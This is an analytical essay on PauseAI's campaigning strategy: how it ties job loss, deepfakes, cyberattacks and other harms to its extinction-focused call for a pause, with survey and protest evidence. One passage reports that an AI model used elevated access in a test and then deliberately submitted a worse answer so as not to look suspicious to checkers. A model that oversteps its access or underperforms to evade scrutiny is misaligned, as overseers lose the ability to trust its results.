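# How PauseAI campaigns on AI harms other than extinction

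## PauseAI and the risks it names in its materials

PauseAI is a grassroots movement that campaigns for a worldwide halt to frontier AI development "until we know how to do it safely and under democratic ...". Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose systems at a given time. Joep Meindertsma founded the movement in 2023, and its volunteers protest outside AI companies, lobby politicians and run local groups. Their proposal would ban general systems more powerful than today's. According to PauseAI's *FAQ*, nearly all existing AI and most future AI would stay legal.

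The fear behind the demand is mostly a fear of extinction. Nobody yet knows how to guarantee that an AI system far more capable than people would act as people want, a difficulty that researchers call the alignment problem. PauseAI's leaders think that a company which builds such a system before solving the problem might get everyone killed. On how likely this is, PauseAI defers to surveys in its FAQ. AI safety researchers put the chance of a very bad outcome, such as extinction, anywhere from 2% to 97%, with an average of 30%. AI researchers in general gave a mean of about 14% and a median of 5%. (PauseAI concedes that selection may bias the two figures, in opposite directions.)

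Yet the organisation also talks about job loss, deepfakes (convincing fake images, video or audio of real people), cyberattacks and damage to democracy. Part of the reason is that it needs many supporters, which gives it an obvious motive to welcome people with other worries. Da Rui and Fournes argue in *Existential AI safety needs an effective social movement. PauseAI is building it*, a 2026 appeal to funders, that politicians rarely act on a danger that no voter raises with them. They give the example of Saskia Bricmont, a member of the European Parliament who agreed with PauseAI at a conference in Brussels but asked for more public support. The other worries are also easier to bring up because people have already encountered some of these harms, whereas PauseAI itself writes in its FAQ that current models are not an existential threat.

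### The federation and PauseAI US

Transformer's *A brief guide to the groups protesting over AI* traces the idea of a pause to an open letter that the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, published in March 2023. PauseAI announced its first protest, outside OpenAI, that May. PauseAI does not expect any company or country to stop alone, because they are racing one another. Its *Theory of Change* proposes two ways around this. One is a treaty, like those that banned blinding laser weapons and the chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. The other is to halt the supply of AI chips, which depends on very few firms. Nvidia designs most of the chips, TSMC makes them, and ASML builds the machines that TSMC uses.

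PauseAI is a federation of chapters, such as PauseAI UK and PauseAI France, coordinated by PauseAI Global, whose paid executives set strategy and allocate resources. Maxime Fournes, the chief executive, is a former machine learning engineer who previously led the French chapter, according to PauseAI's *Meet our new CEO, Maxime Fournes*.

PauseAI is a small operation. In a post asking for more money, Da Rui and Fournes put its total spending since 2023 at about $600,000, for an organised presence in more than 15 countries and a London march of 300 people. They expected the money to run out in October 2026. According to *One year of PauseAI UK*, PauseAI Global could fund the British chapter only to the end of June 2026.

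PauseAI US has been a separate California nonprofit since January 2024, according to PauseAI's legal information. *Pause AI and Stop AI* (Goldman, 2026) identifies Holly Elmore as its founder and executive director. Even so, early in 2026 PauseAI still listed Elmore on its website alongside the heads of the national chapters. Da Rui and Fournes later opened the funding appeal with a note that PauseAI US was "a distinct entity with a different leadership team and approach", but in August their readers still pressed them on the connection.

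In late summer 2026 Fournes emailed supporters to say that PauseAI no longer endorsed the leadership of PauseAI US, because of public attacks on individuals. Elmore had written that it is wrong to work for the AI companies or to defend them, and that there is no right way to tell such people so. PauseAI holds that campaigners may condemn what people do but not their character, and it treats attacks on character as a breach of its commitment to nonviolence. Its 2026 statement *Respectful dialogue will create the conditions for an AI pause* set out a similar ethic of good faith and condemned the attacks on Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and on his home. Several supporters thought it absurd to class a judgement of someone's character with violence, while others said that Elmore's tone had put them off joining. PauseAI did not cite any disagreement over which AI harms to campaign on.

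### Extinction and other harms on the website

PauseAI's general page on the risks of AI summarises them in the line "AI threatens our democracy, our technology, and our species." Extinction comes last in that line but gets far more room than any other harm on the site as a whole. An index of the site that PauseAI kept in early 2026 listed six pages on extinction or AI takeover, covering the basic case, concrete scenarios, the likelihood of a takeover, rebuttals to sceptics, experts' estimates of the odds, and the psychology of thinking about the end of the world. Only two pages were about another single harm, one on cyberattacks and one on environmental damage. Job loss, deepfakes, bioweapons and concentration of power had no pages of their own, though job loss gained one with a campaign later that year. In *Learn Why AI Safety Matters*, PauseAI's reading list for newcomers, the general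 risks page comes first, followed by the pages on existential risk and takeover.

PauseAI's *Cybersecurity risks from frontier AI models* is the best place to see how the group handles a harm other than extinction at length, and it doesn't mention extinction at all. The Pegasus spyware took hundreds of millions of dollars to develop, because finding "zero-day" flaws (ones that nobody has yet discovered) takes rare skill and a lot of time. PauseAI argues that a capable enough AI would make that skill cheap. It then describes attacks on power grids, banks and military equipment, and imagines a virus that exploits many unknown flaws at once and spreads to almost any computer. The attackers it describes are criminals, terrorists and states, though one sentence adds that a misaligned AI, meaning one whose goals conflict with its makers', could also build and release such a virus by itself.

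PauseAI lists four remedies and says the first, banning the training of models that can find zero-day flaws, is the safest. A reader worried about hacking could therefore come to support a pause without thinking about extinction.

The evidence on that page is old. It rests on GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 model, which could exploit 87% of a set of tested vulnerabilities when its predecessor could exploit none, and PauseAI calls the danger "limited" because AI could not yet match the best human hackers. The page presents cyberattacks as a direct reason for a pause, while a 2026 article in PauseAI's newsletter uses them to introduce the risk of losing control of AI. *Anthropic has just built an AI that could take down the internet* opens with the threat of a cyberattack from Anthropic's model Mythos. It goes on to report that in one test Mythos used elevated access to find the right answer, then submitted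 a slightly worse one because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks". The article then turns to the alignment problem, which it describes as unsolved, and to Anthropic's admission that its controls might not stop much more advanced systems from acting catastrophically.

PauseAI gives bioweapons and concentrated power much less attention than cyberattacks. Its agreed positions mention "misuse" without naming weapons. Da Rui and Fournes complain that AI companies do not worry enough about concentration of power. PauseAI's demand addresses that concern more fully than any of its web pages, since it includes democratic control as well as safety. A perfectly obedient superintelligence controlled by one company would not meet that demand.

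### What PauseAI tells its own people to say

PauseAI lists "Diversity in risks, uniformity in desires" among its values. It explains that supporters may worry about extinction, cybersecurity or the effect of AI on democracy, and that the wish for a pause unites them. They need not rank the dangers or share each other's fears. But PauseAI bars partisan politics and has no opinions on anything outside AI.

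PauseAI's *Communication Strategy*, which gives instructions to volunteers, lists six "narratives that we push". The fourth, "Existing AI harms will get worse", covers deepfakes, job loss, surveillance, misinformation and polarisation. PauseAI argues that AI already causes these harms and that more powerful AI will make them worse, so a pause is needed to prevent that.

The second step holds only in part. A pause would stop companies from building stronger systems, but it would not withdraw the ones people already have, which PauseAI says would mostly remain legal. Someone who makes deepfakes with an existing model could carry on, and an employer could go on replacing staff with existing software for years. PauseAI can fairly tell a worried illustrator or call-centre worker that a pause would keep the problem from growing with each new model, but it cannot promise that a pause would reverse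 the damage. The argument for a pause is stronger for harms that depend on abilities AI does not yet have, which is one reason the hacking argument supports a pause better than the deepfake argument does.

In the same document, PauseAI lists trade unions as a target audience, alongside students, journalists and politicians. Its reasons are that unions are highly organised, that their members' jobs are at risk and that they "can help out". Unions are the only audience listed partly because of a harm other than extinction. On a page for possible partners, PauseAI addresses eleven kinds of group, from think tanks to social media influencers, but not unions, and it describes the risks throughout as extreme or catastrophic.

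PauseAI also forbids "tactical self-censorship", by which it means protecting one's credibility by playing down how worried one is or which policies one thinks necessary. It says that some AI governance organisations do this, and that if everyone did, nobody would be left to tell the truth. A volunteer may still open a conversation with job loss, but the rule seems to forbid leaving extinction unmentioned because the listener might laugh. In the same strategy, PauseAI tells volunteers to answer disbelief by citing expert surveys and the leading scientists who share the fear.

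PauseAI's chapters have some freedom in how they campaign, but all must adopt the ten statements in its *Core Positions*. Two of these cover how extinction relates to other harms. Position 5 states that creating artificial general intelligence (AGI), or anything smarter, before solving alignment "represents an existential or civilisation-scale threat". AGI is roughly AI that can match people at most kinds of thinking. Position 8 states that disinformation, bias and job displacement are real and that the speed of AI progress makes them worse, but adds that addressing only today's harms, without regard to where the technology is heading, "would be a fundamental error". A chapter may therefore campaign on extinction alone, since Position 5 has no matching condition, but campaigning only on jobs would conflict with Position 8.

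PauseAI's spokesperson's guide advises beginning with "what people already see" rather than with science fiction. Its examples are AI that writes emails, generates images and replaces customer service workers. Spokespeople should then say that this is only the beginning, that the systems are improving fast, that there may be less than a decade left to act, and that nobody knows how to make the systems safe. Of the three opening examples, only the replacement of workers is a harm, and it serves to show how powerful AI has become before the spokesperson moves on to the alignment problem.

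### Where other harms shade into extinction

Deepfakes and biased software are mostly easy to distinguish from extinction risks, but bioweapons and concentrated power are harder to classify. If AI helped a small group design and release a sufficiently lethal pathogen, the result could be extinction or something close to it, even though the AI might have done exactly what its users asked. A government or company could, without killing anyone, use AI to make itself impossible to remove. Many writers would still count that outcome as an existential risk, a term that covers the permanent loss of human control over the future as well as extinction.

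Ordinary harms might also combine. In *A polycrisis threat model for AI*, Bales (2025) describes how AI could cause a series of harms, such as disinformation and a growing concentration of wealth and power, that make one another worse until together they cause or amount to a catastrophe. A public divided by disinformation, for instance, would find it harder to resist a company or faction that is gathering power. This account does not show that such an outcome is likely. In *Maybe job displacement is an extreme risk*, jesswhittles suggests that mass job loss could lead to total human disempowerment, and notes that few people who worry about extreme risks treat job loss as their problem.

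If any of this is right, an activist who talks about bioweapons or runaway corporate power may still be talking about extinction. Whether this is also true of job loss depends on the kind of job loss. Redundancies at a bank do not raise that concern, but an economy that no longer needs people and is run by systems they cannot overrule is close to what PauseAI's leaders fear.

### Coalition, entry point and extinction first

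PauseAI's materials support more than one way of using these harms, and people in and around the movement often fail to distinguish them. One is to build a *shared-demand coalition*, an alliance of people who back the same demand for different reasons and need not agree on those reasons. The principle behind this approach is "Diversity in risks, uniformity in desires." For example, a nurse worried about her job and a programmer worried about extinction form a very small coalition of this kind if they sign the same petition for a treaty and never discuss which danger is worse.

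An *entry-point message* opens with a familiar harm to lead the listener to extinction risk. The title of PauseAI's 2026 jobs campaign, *AI not just coming for your job*, is an example. Such a message fails if a nurse hears it and goes home thinking only about her job, even if she signs the petition. A coalition, by contrast, can succeed even if she stays in it for years and her reasons never change.

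An *extinction-first message* leads with extinction risk and uses other issues to bring it up. PauseAI tells passers-by on one of its flyers that AI experts have warned of extinction and that ignoring them would be "stunningly reckless".

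## Uniting people with different worries behind one demand

The argument for uniting people behind one demand has three premises: halting the development of stronger AI would reduce many harms at once, people can back a halt without agreeing on which harm is worst, and politicians respond to organised voters in large numbers. The conclusion is that a campaign open to everyone who wants a halt should get further than one open only to people who fear extinction.

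Someone who doubted that AI would cause extinction, but worried about misinformation, plagiarism, job loss and the climate, asked Holly Elmore of PauseAI US what the movement could offer them. Elmore replied that PauseAI US is a coalition of people who want a pause "for whatever reason they may have". She listed artists worried about copyright and their jobs, members of the actors' union SAG-AFTRA who want to protect their digital identities, diplomats concerned about inequality between rich and poor countries, climate activists, and campaigners against deepfakes. Her own main fear is extinction, but she argued that nobody can predict everything that might go wrong with a powerful technology they don't understand, so stopping makes sense whichever outcome one fears most. She also thinks a pause makes the feud between "AI ethics" (mostly about present harms) and "AI safety" (mostly about catastrophe)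 look silly, because both sides would gain if companies stopped building more powerful models.

Elmore gave no figures for how many members hold each view. A founding director of PauseAI Australia wrote, in a comment on da Rui and Fournes's funding appeal, that about half of the people who join care much less about extinction than about other risks or grievances. If that is typical, PauseAI's membership is already a coalition of people with different worries.

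People who care almost entirely about extinction have made the same argument. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* contains a treaty drafted by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that expects superintelligence to be lethal. They think humanity could probably survive AI-driven unemployment, cyberattacks and even new biological weapons, and they want a halt mainly to prevent an AI takeover. But they note that a halt would also help with unemployment and misuse, so people who don't share their main fear might support it.

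Another argument for an alliance is that people with different worries about AI have a common opponent. Whether today's AI is an overhyped text predictor or close to superintelligence, the argument goes, a handful of companies are risking other people's lives and answering to nobody, so everyone who objects should join forces to slow them down. Advocates point to solar geoengineering (cooling the planet by reflecting sunlight), where they say much smaller coalitions have blocked development for a decade. But people who object to unaccountable companies may not agree on what to demand. They could just as well ask for antitrust cases or public ownership, and a government that nationalised the companies could keep building the same systems.

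### What a pause would do about five harms

The first premise depends on exactly what would stop. PauseAI would ban general systems more powerful than today's. Scher and colleagues propose stricter rules. They would prohibit new training runs above 10^24 arithmetic operations, require approval and monitoring above 10^22, and restrict research into better algorithms, which let developers get more capable models from the same computing power. The upper limit is below the roughly 4 × 10^24 operations used to train DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model that anyone can already download. Under both proposals, people could keep using existing AI.

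A pause would protect workers from job loss if AI can't do their jobs yet. If current models can draft a contract but can't run a court case, a pause would protect trial work for as long as it lasted and give governments time to prepare. It would not bring back work that employers have already handed to existing models.

A pause would help least with deepfakes. Many of the tools are narrow systems that only make images or voices, so a ban on more powerful general systems might not stop them from improving. A pause could prevent future AI agents from running entire fraud or harassment campaigns on their own. But the actors in Elmore's coalition would probably benefit more from a law on the use of their likenesses, or from reliable records of where a video came from.

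A pause could only partly address cyberattacks. Attackers can keep their own copies of open models, which anyone can download, so no treaty could reliably recall them. A pause could still keep the next generation of models out of attackers' hands while defenders fixed known weaknesses, although defenders would also have to manage without stronger models.

Timing matters most for bioweapons, because a single successful attack could kill millions of people. A pause would prevent companies from building a general model that could guide non-experts through the steps they can't yet do on their own. It would not remove existing models, specialised biology software or the laboratory supplies an attacker needs. If no model has this capability yet, the danger is a very strong reason to pause. But a pause can't remove the capability from an open model that already has it, and in that case controls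 on pathogens and DNA orders matter more.

Concentration of power is the hardest of the five to judge. A halt would stop any company or government from using a much more capable system to make itself impossible to challenge. But it would not reduce the wealth, data or political influence that AI companies already have, and it might protect whoever is ahead when development stops.

Enforcement would also give power to the enforcers. Scher and colleagues propose a treaty body led by the United States and China, with inspectors monitoring large collections of AI chips. They concede that this opens some routes to authoritarianism, but think the current path is riskier. Under PauseAI UK's plan, an international agency would decide when developers can safely resume, and would control any superhuman AI before its release. Any sufficiently large group of countries could veto a release. The veto is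 an important safeguard because without it the plan would give one institution control of the most powerful technology in the world.

So a pause would block one way each harm could get worse, though it would matter far more to some members of a coalition than to others. They can still sign the same petition, but the difference becomes important if a government offers something less than a pause. An actor who gets a good law on deepfakes has a reason to stop campaigning, and the people worried about extinction would then have lost an ally without gaining anything.

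### Why numbers might move politicians

PauseAI leaders Da Rui and Fournes leave the technical argument to policy experts and don't expect ordinary supporters to win it. They say that when politicians receive many letters, even clumsy ones, they take them as a sign of how many voters care enough to write and will remember the issue at an election. They also think politicians are afraid of being wrong alone, and that a visible movement eases this fear. They compare it to choosing a restaurant for a date, where nobody blames you much if a busy place turns out to be bad, but you get the blame if you picked an empty one.

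A commenter from CeSIA, a French AI safety organisation, objected that the American government had banned Fable, an Anthropic model, without any visible public movement asking it to. Fournes conceded that governments sometimes act without one, but argued that a lasting international pause would go against a powerful industry and what governments see as their interests, so it needs public pressure behind it. An executive can also reverse its own overnight decisions just as quickly. This seems right about what makes a pause last, but it doesn't show that a march is the best way to apply the pressure. The commenter thought surveys could already show legislators and candidates that voters support a slowdown.

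Da Rui and Fournes base their account of what impresses politicians on Charles Tilly, a scholar of social movements, who listed worthiness, unity, numbers and commitment. A coalition adds numbers but may weaken unity. Da Rui and Fournes want politicians to hear a consistent description of both the problem and the solution, but members of a coalition built around a shared demand describe different problems by design. The solution, at least, has to stay the same, and it didn't quite do so in PauseAI's biggest experiment with a coalition.

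### The London march

On 28 February 2026 PauseAI UK marched through London with Pull the Plug, a group set up at the end of 2025 to focus on the harms of current AI. According to Transformer's *‘Scream if you want to move slower!’*, its founders were Frieda Lurken, who also helped start the climate group Extinction Rebellion, and Harry Atkinson, a former film story editor. The group says in its *About Us* that it is not anti-AI. It wants the government to fund citizens' assemblies, in which ordinary people hear from experts and then make binding decisions about AI. Smaller partners in the march included Assemble, which also campaigns for citizens' assemblies, and Mad Youth Organise.

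Before the march, a PauseAI UK organiser wrote that PauseAI and Pull the Plug would keep their brands clearly distinct, so that PauseAI's message remained about the risks of future AI. The groups had separate sign-up pages. PauseAI opened its demand with scientists' warnings of extinction and called on the head of every AI company to support a "pause in principle", meaning that they would stop if everyone else stopped at the same time and independent auditors checked. It counted Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind as already supporting this. On the page *March Against The Machines*, Pull the Plug asked for citizens' assemblies and did not mention a pause. MLex's *Back stronger AI safeguards and 'democratic control,' campaigners urge UK govt* (2026) reports that the coalition put both requests to the government after the march.

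A pause and a public assembly are separate demands, and either could be met without the other. An assembly could listen to the experts and vote to continue development, while the companies could endorse a pause and give the public no say in it. Some marchers treated the two demands as one. An Extinction Rebellion volunteer wrote in Extinction Rebellion UK's *March Against the Machines* (2026), "We were asking for a pause", meaning one long enough for people to decide together what to build. PauseAI also wants democratic control, but its pause would continue until developers knew how to proceed safely, which could take much longer than a public decision.

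The marchers set off from OpenAI's office and stopped outside Meta, Google DeepMind and Google. At DeepMind, Fournes said the crowd had come with different concerns, including safety, labour, art and democracy, and had all concluded that AI should "slow down". The other speeches also reflected different concerns. Irina Tavera, PauseAI's organising director, warned of autonomous weapons and compared AI with nuclear weapons to argue that rival countries can cooperate. Rachael Kent, an academic who had won a class action against Apple over its App Store, talked about corporate power and hardly mentioned AI. Transformer reported that PauseAI's leadership spoke of existential risk, though one attendee later complained that a PauseAI speech had left extinction out.

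The crowd was just as mixed. Transformer met three picture-book authors and illustrators, one of whom had spent six hours making a flag that called AI "the thief of everything", and a computer scientist worried about extinction. Many people brought up data centres and their water use. A pause wouldn't address that complaint well, since existing data centres could keep running existing models, although companies might build fewer new ones. But the organisers had evidently reached people well outside the usual AI safety crowd, since people Transformer asked about that week's big AI story, a dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon, hadn't been following it.

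Witnesses gave different accounts of how much of the day was about extinction. *Thoughts on the Pause AI protest* (2026), a blog post by a first-time protester who expects superintelligence to kill everyone, describes a "generic lefty anti-big-tech" mood with a few references to extinction. The blogger guessed that Pull the Plug and the smaller groups had brought most of the speakers. Evans (2026), who mocked the event for *The Spectator* in *My lesson in misery from an anti-AI march*, heard marchers enthusiastically repeat a chant that "Big AI" would kill every one of them. A commenter on the blog post had started a similar chant at the front and thought that only some people took it up. These accounts could all be accurate, because people in different parts of a moving crowd hear different things.

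### How many people came, and for whom

Most estimates put the march at around 300 people. PauseAI (2026) reported more than 300, and Transformer about 300 at the peak. The blogger estimated about 300, with an 80% chance that the true number was between 200 and 500. Pull the Plug's figure of 500 covers the whole day, including the assembly afterwards. Evans counted about 100 at the opening rally. The Extinction Rebellion volunteer wrote of "thousands", which is surely wrong. Another Extinction Rebellion text, which Salleh (2026) reposted in *for concern of biocultural regionalists*, puts the number at nearly 300.

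PauseAI's share is much less certain. PauseAI UK said the two main groups had equal numbers, and a commenter calculated from this that PauseAI had brought about 150 people. Joseph Miller, the director of PauseAI UK, thought this was a slight underestimate because PauseAI had more sign-ups and many people had come for both groups. But another attendee, also relying partly on sign-ups, guessed that Pull the Plug's supporters outnumbered PauseAI's by three to one, which would mean PauseAI brought about 75 people. The blogger saw that about half of the people holding placards had PauseAI-style ones and a third had Pull the Plug's, but organisers were handing out placards, so this doesn't establish each group's share.

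Transformer estimated that a few dozen people attended PauseAI's protest the previous summer. PauseAI's own turnout probably grew, but much of the jump to 300 came from having partners. The coalition succeeded if the aim was a big march, but the size of the march is weaker evidence of how many people will turn out for a pause.

### Did the closing assembly converge on a pause?

After the march people went to a church hall for food and a discussion, which the blogger thought Pull the Plug had organised. Da Rui and Fournes later told potential funders that attendees who had come because of current harms "converged on the pause ask of their own accord". If true, this would be striking, because people who had marched beside PauseAI for their own reasons would have independently adopted its solution.

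An attendee denied it in the comments. By this account, people sat at tables of about eight and shared their concerns, one person from each table summarised them, and someone then summarised the summaries. They didn't converge on anything, and the attendee didn't think anyone had changed their mind. Extinction appeared on several tables' lists because people who already believed in it had raised it. The organisers had already agreed before the march to demand a pause, and the attendee suspected that somebody had later confused the order of events.

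The blogger's account fits this better than it fits PauseAI's. At the blogger's table, three people worried mostly about extinction and three about other things. Another table reported that they could all agree on letting people hide the AI buttons in apps like WhatsApp. The final summary put extinction first in a long list. The blogger admits to having mostly stopped listening by then, so neither witness can rule out that some people came round to a pause at a table they couldn't hear. But da Rui and Fournes describe a general convergence without citing a vote or tally, and on this evidence it probably didn't happen.

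The denial needs a small correction. PauseAI had certainly fixed its demand in advance, but it is less clear that every partner had adopted it, since Pull the Plug was recruiting marchers without mentioning a pause. Even a unanimous assembly would have been weak evidence of public opinion, because its members had just spent an afternoon protesting against AI companies. A proper citizens' assembly selects its members to resemble the population.

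### Separate marches, and a joint walkout in America

By the end of the year the two groups were marching separately. Mills (2026) reports in *Extinction Rebellion Targets Downing Street Over AI* that PauseAI drew about 1,000 people on 21 November to demand a moratorium, and that Pull the Plug and Extinction Rebellion brought hundreds to Downing Street on 5 December. Mills doesn't explain why they marched separately, and the different dates don't prove that they had fallen out.

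Pull the Plug had kept the name "March Against the Machines", and in *Let People Control AI* it invited any organisation concerned about AI to join. It asked for regulation and democratic oversight, again without mentioning a pause. People registering through *Sign Up to March Against the Machines* could choose to walk with climate, anti-racist, LGBTQ+, trade union or student blocs. The options included "other" but no bloc for AI safety.

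*Extinction fear boost for Pause AI* (Foot, 2026) reports that tens of thousands of people signed up with PauseAI within days in September, after news of rogue AI agents and a warning of a 10% chance of human extinction by the end of the decade. Signing up is much easier than marching, and a campaign can't schedule that kind of news, but fear of extinction still drew far more sign-ups than the February coalition had drawn marchers.

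The shared-demand model looks stronger in the United States. The Pittsburgh AI Safety Coalition, which an activist founded in 2026 to work for an international treaty, includes a student group, the Pitt Democrats and two unions of about 1,000 members each. On a larger scale, Irreplaceable called a *National Walkout to Freeze AI* for 20 October with a single demand, "Freeze AI Now". The partners included National Nurses United, the climate group Sunrise Movement and the Women's March. Alongside their appeal, the organisers quoted a warning that AI could kill all humans. PauseAI was not listed as a partner.

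## Job loss as a way to introduce extinction risk

PauseAI ran its own campaign about work in 2026, which aimed to do more than win workers' support for a shared demand. Da Rui and Fournes describe worries about jobs as an "accessible entry point into the deeper conversation about catastrophic and existential risk".

Using job loss to introduce extinction risk works only if more people listen to a message about jobs than would listen to one about extinction. Some of those listeners then have to join PauseAI, or at least write to a politician, and later start worrying about extinction themselves. A campaign could succeed at any of these steps and fail at the next. For instance, a chapter could fill a hall with translators worried about their jobs, but none of them might join or write to a politician.

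PauseAI UK thinks many people will find job automation or killer robots more motivating than extinction, because those dangers are already becoming tangible and are easier to picture. It considers them important in their own right, but also expects concern about them to lead people to face the risk of extinction. This is because it sees AI risks as a single spectrum that the world moves along as AI becomes more powerful.

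PauseAI UK also expects people to be persuaded mostly by AI progress itself. It imagines that the amount of evidence people need before they worry about superhuman AI follows a bell curve, and that each advance convinces more of them. If that is right, a chapter that recruits an accountant worried about her job only needs to keep her involved until advances in AI make her fear extinction, without having to argue her into it. But she might have come to fear it without any jobs campaign, and PauseAI UK thinks that focusing on future AI lets it grow faster than groups focused on current harms. The main benefit of recruiting her early is that she would already know how to organise.

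### From automation to extinction

PauseAI's *AI is not just coming for your job*, the campaign's main web page, begins with OpenAI's stated aim of building "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". PauseAI adds that Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI want the same thing, and lists occupations at risk, from lawyers and radiologists to drivers. It then extends the concern from wages to power as well, asking what would become of a society whose former workers "no longer have a seat at the table".

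PauseAI next discusses the decisions that companies and public bodies are handing to AI, such as who gets a job, a loan, a diagnosis or bail. People used to make these decisions, and there was someone to call when they got one wrong. PauseAI argues that nobody now fully understands the systems or is accountable for them.

It brings up extinction only after this. The companies want systems that are better than people at everything, including building more powerful AI. Their own researchers admit that they don't know how to keep such systems under human control, and Nobel laureates and leading AI scientists have warned that the result could be human extinction.

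The passage about loans and bail is the weakest part of this argument. A bank could let every rejected applicant appeal to a human, and a reader who cares about that has no particular reason to start worrying about superintelligence. Job loss is much more closely connected to extinction, because AI research is itself a job. A company that could automate all desk work could automate its own researchers, and its systems might then improve faster than anyone could check them. So a reader who believes AI will soon be able to do every job has already accepted much of what the extinction argument assumes about AI's abilities. PauseAI still has to persuade that reader that nobody could control such an AI.

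PauseAI's demand addresses extinction risk better than job loss. It calls for a pause on the most dangerous systems until their builders can prove to independent evaluators that they are safe. A company might one day prove this and then release a safe system that does everyone's work. PauseAI's usual demand for democratic control would give the public a chance to refuse such a system, but PauseAI doesn't repeat that demand on the campaign page. It does warn readers that this is "not a campaign to save any one job".

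### What the chapters did

PauseAI said its chapters would collect stories from workers, students, parents, patients and creative workers about what AI was doing to their lives and what they feared would come next. The chapters would also build coalitions with unions, student groups, parents' associations, health workers and the creative industries, and meet elected officials. PauseAI planned a global day of action for the summer, but its outcome is unclear.

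Da Rui and Fournes wrote in June, while the campaign was still running, and give results only for France. PauseAI France ran a public survey that *Le Monde* shared with its readers, and published an op-ed in *Le Nouvel Obs*. It held simultaneous demonstrations in three cities, brought in six partner organisations and collected more than seventy testimonies, which it reused as campaign material. Supporters sent decision-makers an estimated 1,000 or more emails through Activoice, a tool for sending a representative a personalised message in under a minute.

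This is a lot of activity for a small organisation, but it doesn't show how many new people the campaign reached. The chapter already had more than a hundred paying members, and a few hundred people could have sent all the emails if each wrote to several politicians. Da Rui and Fournes don't name the partners or give the survey's findings, so it is hard to tell whether the campaign brought in unions and nurses or mostly groups that already agreed with PauseAI. They also present France as an example of what a strong chapter can do, which suggests other chapters did less.

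By the autumn, PauseAI France was putting the international AI race first. *Une marche pour arrêter la course l’IA va traverser Paris* (Boero, 2026) announced a march for AI safety on 14 November from the American embassy to the Chinese one. The organisers were demanding a treaty to stop the race. The route suited that demand, whereas a march about jobs would more naturally have gone to an employer or a labour ministry.

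### An organiser who gave up on the idea

PauseAI had tried something similar before. In mid-2025 someone who had spent about a year at PauseAI Global wrote on the forum LessWrong about losing faith in the strategy. This organiser had once thought that people who backed a pause for any reason would eventually come to fear extinction, much as people who go vegan for the environment usually come to accept the moral case. Starting with other concerns seemed efficient because more people would listen to them.

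Recruiting them was harder than expected. The organiser found Artists Against Generative AI, a Facebook group with 80,000 members, and persuaded its administrators to share PauseAI's material, but nobody took it up. A few media campaigns about copyright also got little attention. The organiser wasn't sure why, but concluded that the effort had produced no victories or momentum, and that any momentum would have been in the wrong direction.

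These failures count against the idea that a large pool of people with a grievance is easy to recruit. They don't test the vegan analogy, because nobody joined, so nobody had the chance to be persuaded about extinction risk. One weakness of the analogy is that someone who gives up meat for the climate already does what the moral argument requires, so they can accept it without changing anything else. An illustrator who wants payment for her work, by contrast, could get it through a licensing deal instead of a pause.

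Copyright was also a poor entry point, because it mostly concerns how companies trained their existing models and has little to do with what a future system might do. Many of the artists may also have been suspicious of PauseAI's main message. Another LessWrong commenter described a common view among left-leaning people online that AI art is bad, capitalism is the real danger and talk of extinction is industry hype. The jobs campaign avoids some of these problems, so one unsuccessful post in a Facebook group is only modest evidence against it.

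The organiser came to believe that PauseAI should lead with extinction in everything it does and treat other subjects as compromises made to fit the news. The organiser's example of such a compromise was a protest over Google DeepMind's failure to keep safety commitments made at a summit in Seoul. The organiser doubted that those commitments would decide whether humanity survives, but the breach was recent and, in the organiser's view, beyond dispute. The placards, speeches and a comic sketch all gave extinction as a major reason to care.

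The DeepMind protest and the jobs campaign both use a current issue to get attention, and both bring up extinction openly. But readers have to go past the top of the jobs page to learn that PauseAI is worried about extinction, whereas a single placard at the protest was enough to show it.

For a while PauseAI's own messages also emphasised extinction. As it prepared for the September 2025 launch of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, PauseAI told newsletter readers that the coming weeks might bring the most attention to existential risk since the 2023 open letter. New leadership took over that December and was running the jobs campaign by June 2026.

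### Which messages people prefer

Nate Soares, who co-wrote the book, argued in *A case for courage when speaking of AI danger* (2025) that people who fear one thing often talk about another because they expect listeners to receive it better, and that they are often wrong. Listeners also notice embarrassment, so an adviser who mumbles about extinction and gets a cold response has learned little about how a politician would react to a plain statement. One commenter replied that people don't respond well to such abstract dangers, however bravely someone describes them.

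Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) agree with the commenter in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*. Much of their paper is an argument from general psychology. They expect warnings of extinction to fail because people avoid reminders of death, underestimate exponential growth and struggle to engage with dangers they can't relate to their own lives. But they also tested some messages.

The survey ran online on 20 and 21 October 2025, with 1,063 respondents in the United States. It aimed to find which messages would make people most likely to act, for example by signing a petition. It used eighteen messages of similar length, three on each of six themes: jobs, children, mental health, inequality, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk. Each respondent answered fifteen questions. Each question showed four randomly chosen messages, and the respondent picked the most and least compelling.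 On average, respondents saw each message about three times.

Of the six themes, jobs ranked first overall and existential risk last. Messages about children also did well, and their results varied least between wordings. Weapons of mass destruction had a modest appeal, mostly to Trump voters and the oldest respondents. The paper's abstract calls existential risk the worst theme "across all demographics", but it ranked fourth among people aged 18 to 24.

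The test is decent evidence that Americans would rather hear about jobs. It had no speaker, so a speaker's embarrassment can't explain the result. But the test compared messages with each other, so one could come last because the others were better, even if it would have moved people when shown alone. The paper's conclusion that existential risk is ineffective therefore goes too far. Three messages are also a small sample of the ways to talk about a subject. For example, a single message about an AI therapist sharply lowered the average for mental health. Without it, people chose the mental health messages as best and worst about equally often.

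The paper also doesn't show that many more people worry about jobs than about losing control of AI. In a separate survey of about 2,000 people in each of five countries in June 2025, 57% were concerned about AI's effect on employment. The paper reports that around 60% of people in various polls are concerned about losing control of AI. The questions differ, so the numbers aren't strictly comparable, but fear of losing control doesn't appear to be a minority concern. The message test suggests that messages about jobs are better at making people feel they should do something.

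It is also unclear how well an American result applies to PauseAI's chapters, most of which are in Europe. Trippenbach and colleagues cite a European survey in which more than 60% of people viewed AI and robots at work positively. They note that labour protections are generally stronger in Europe, which might make the threat of job loss feel less personal. Workers who are hard to dismiss may have less reason to click on a page about losing their jobs.

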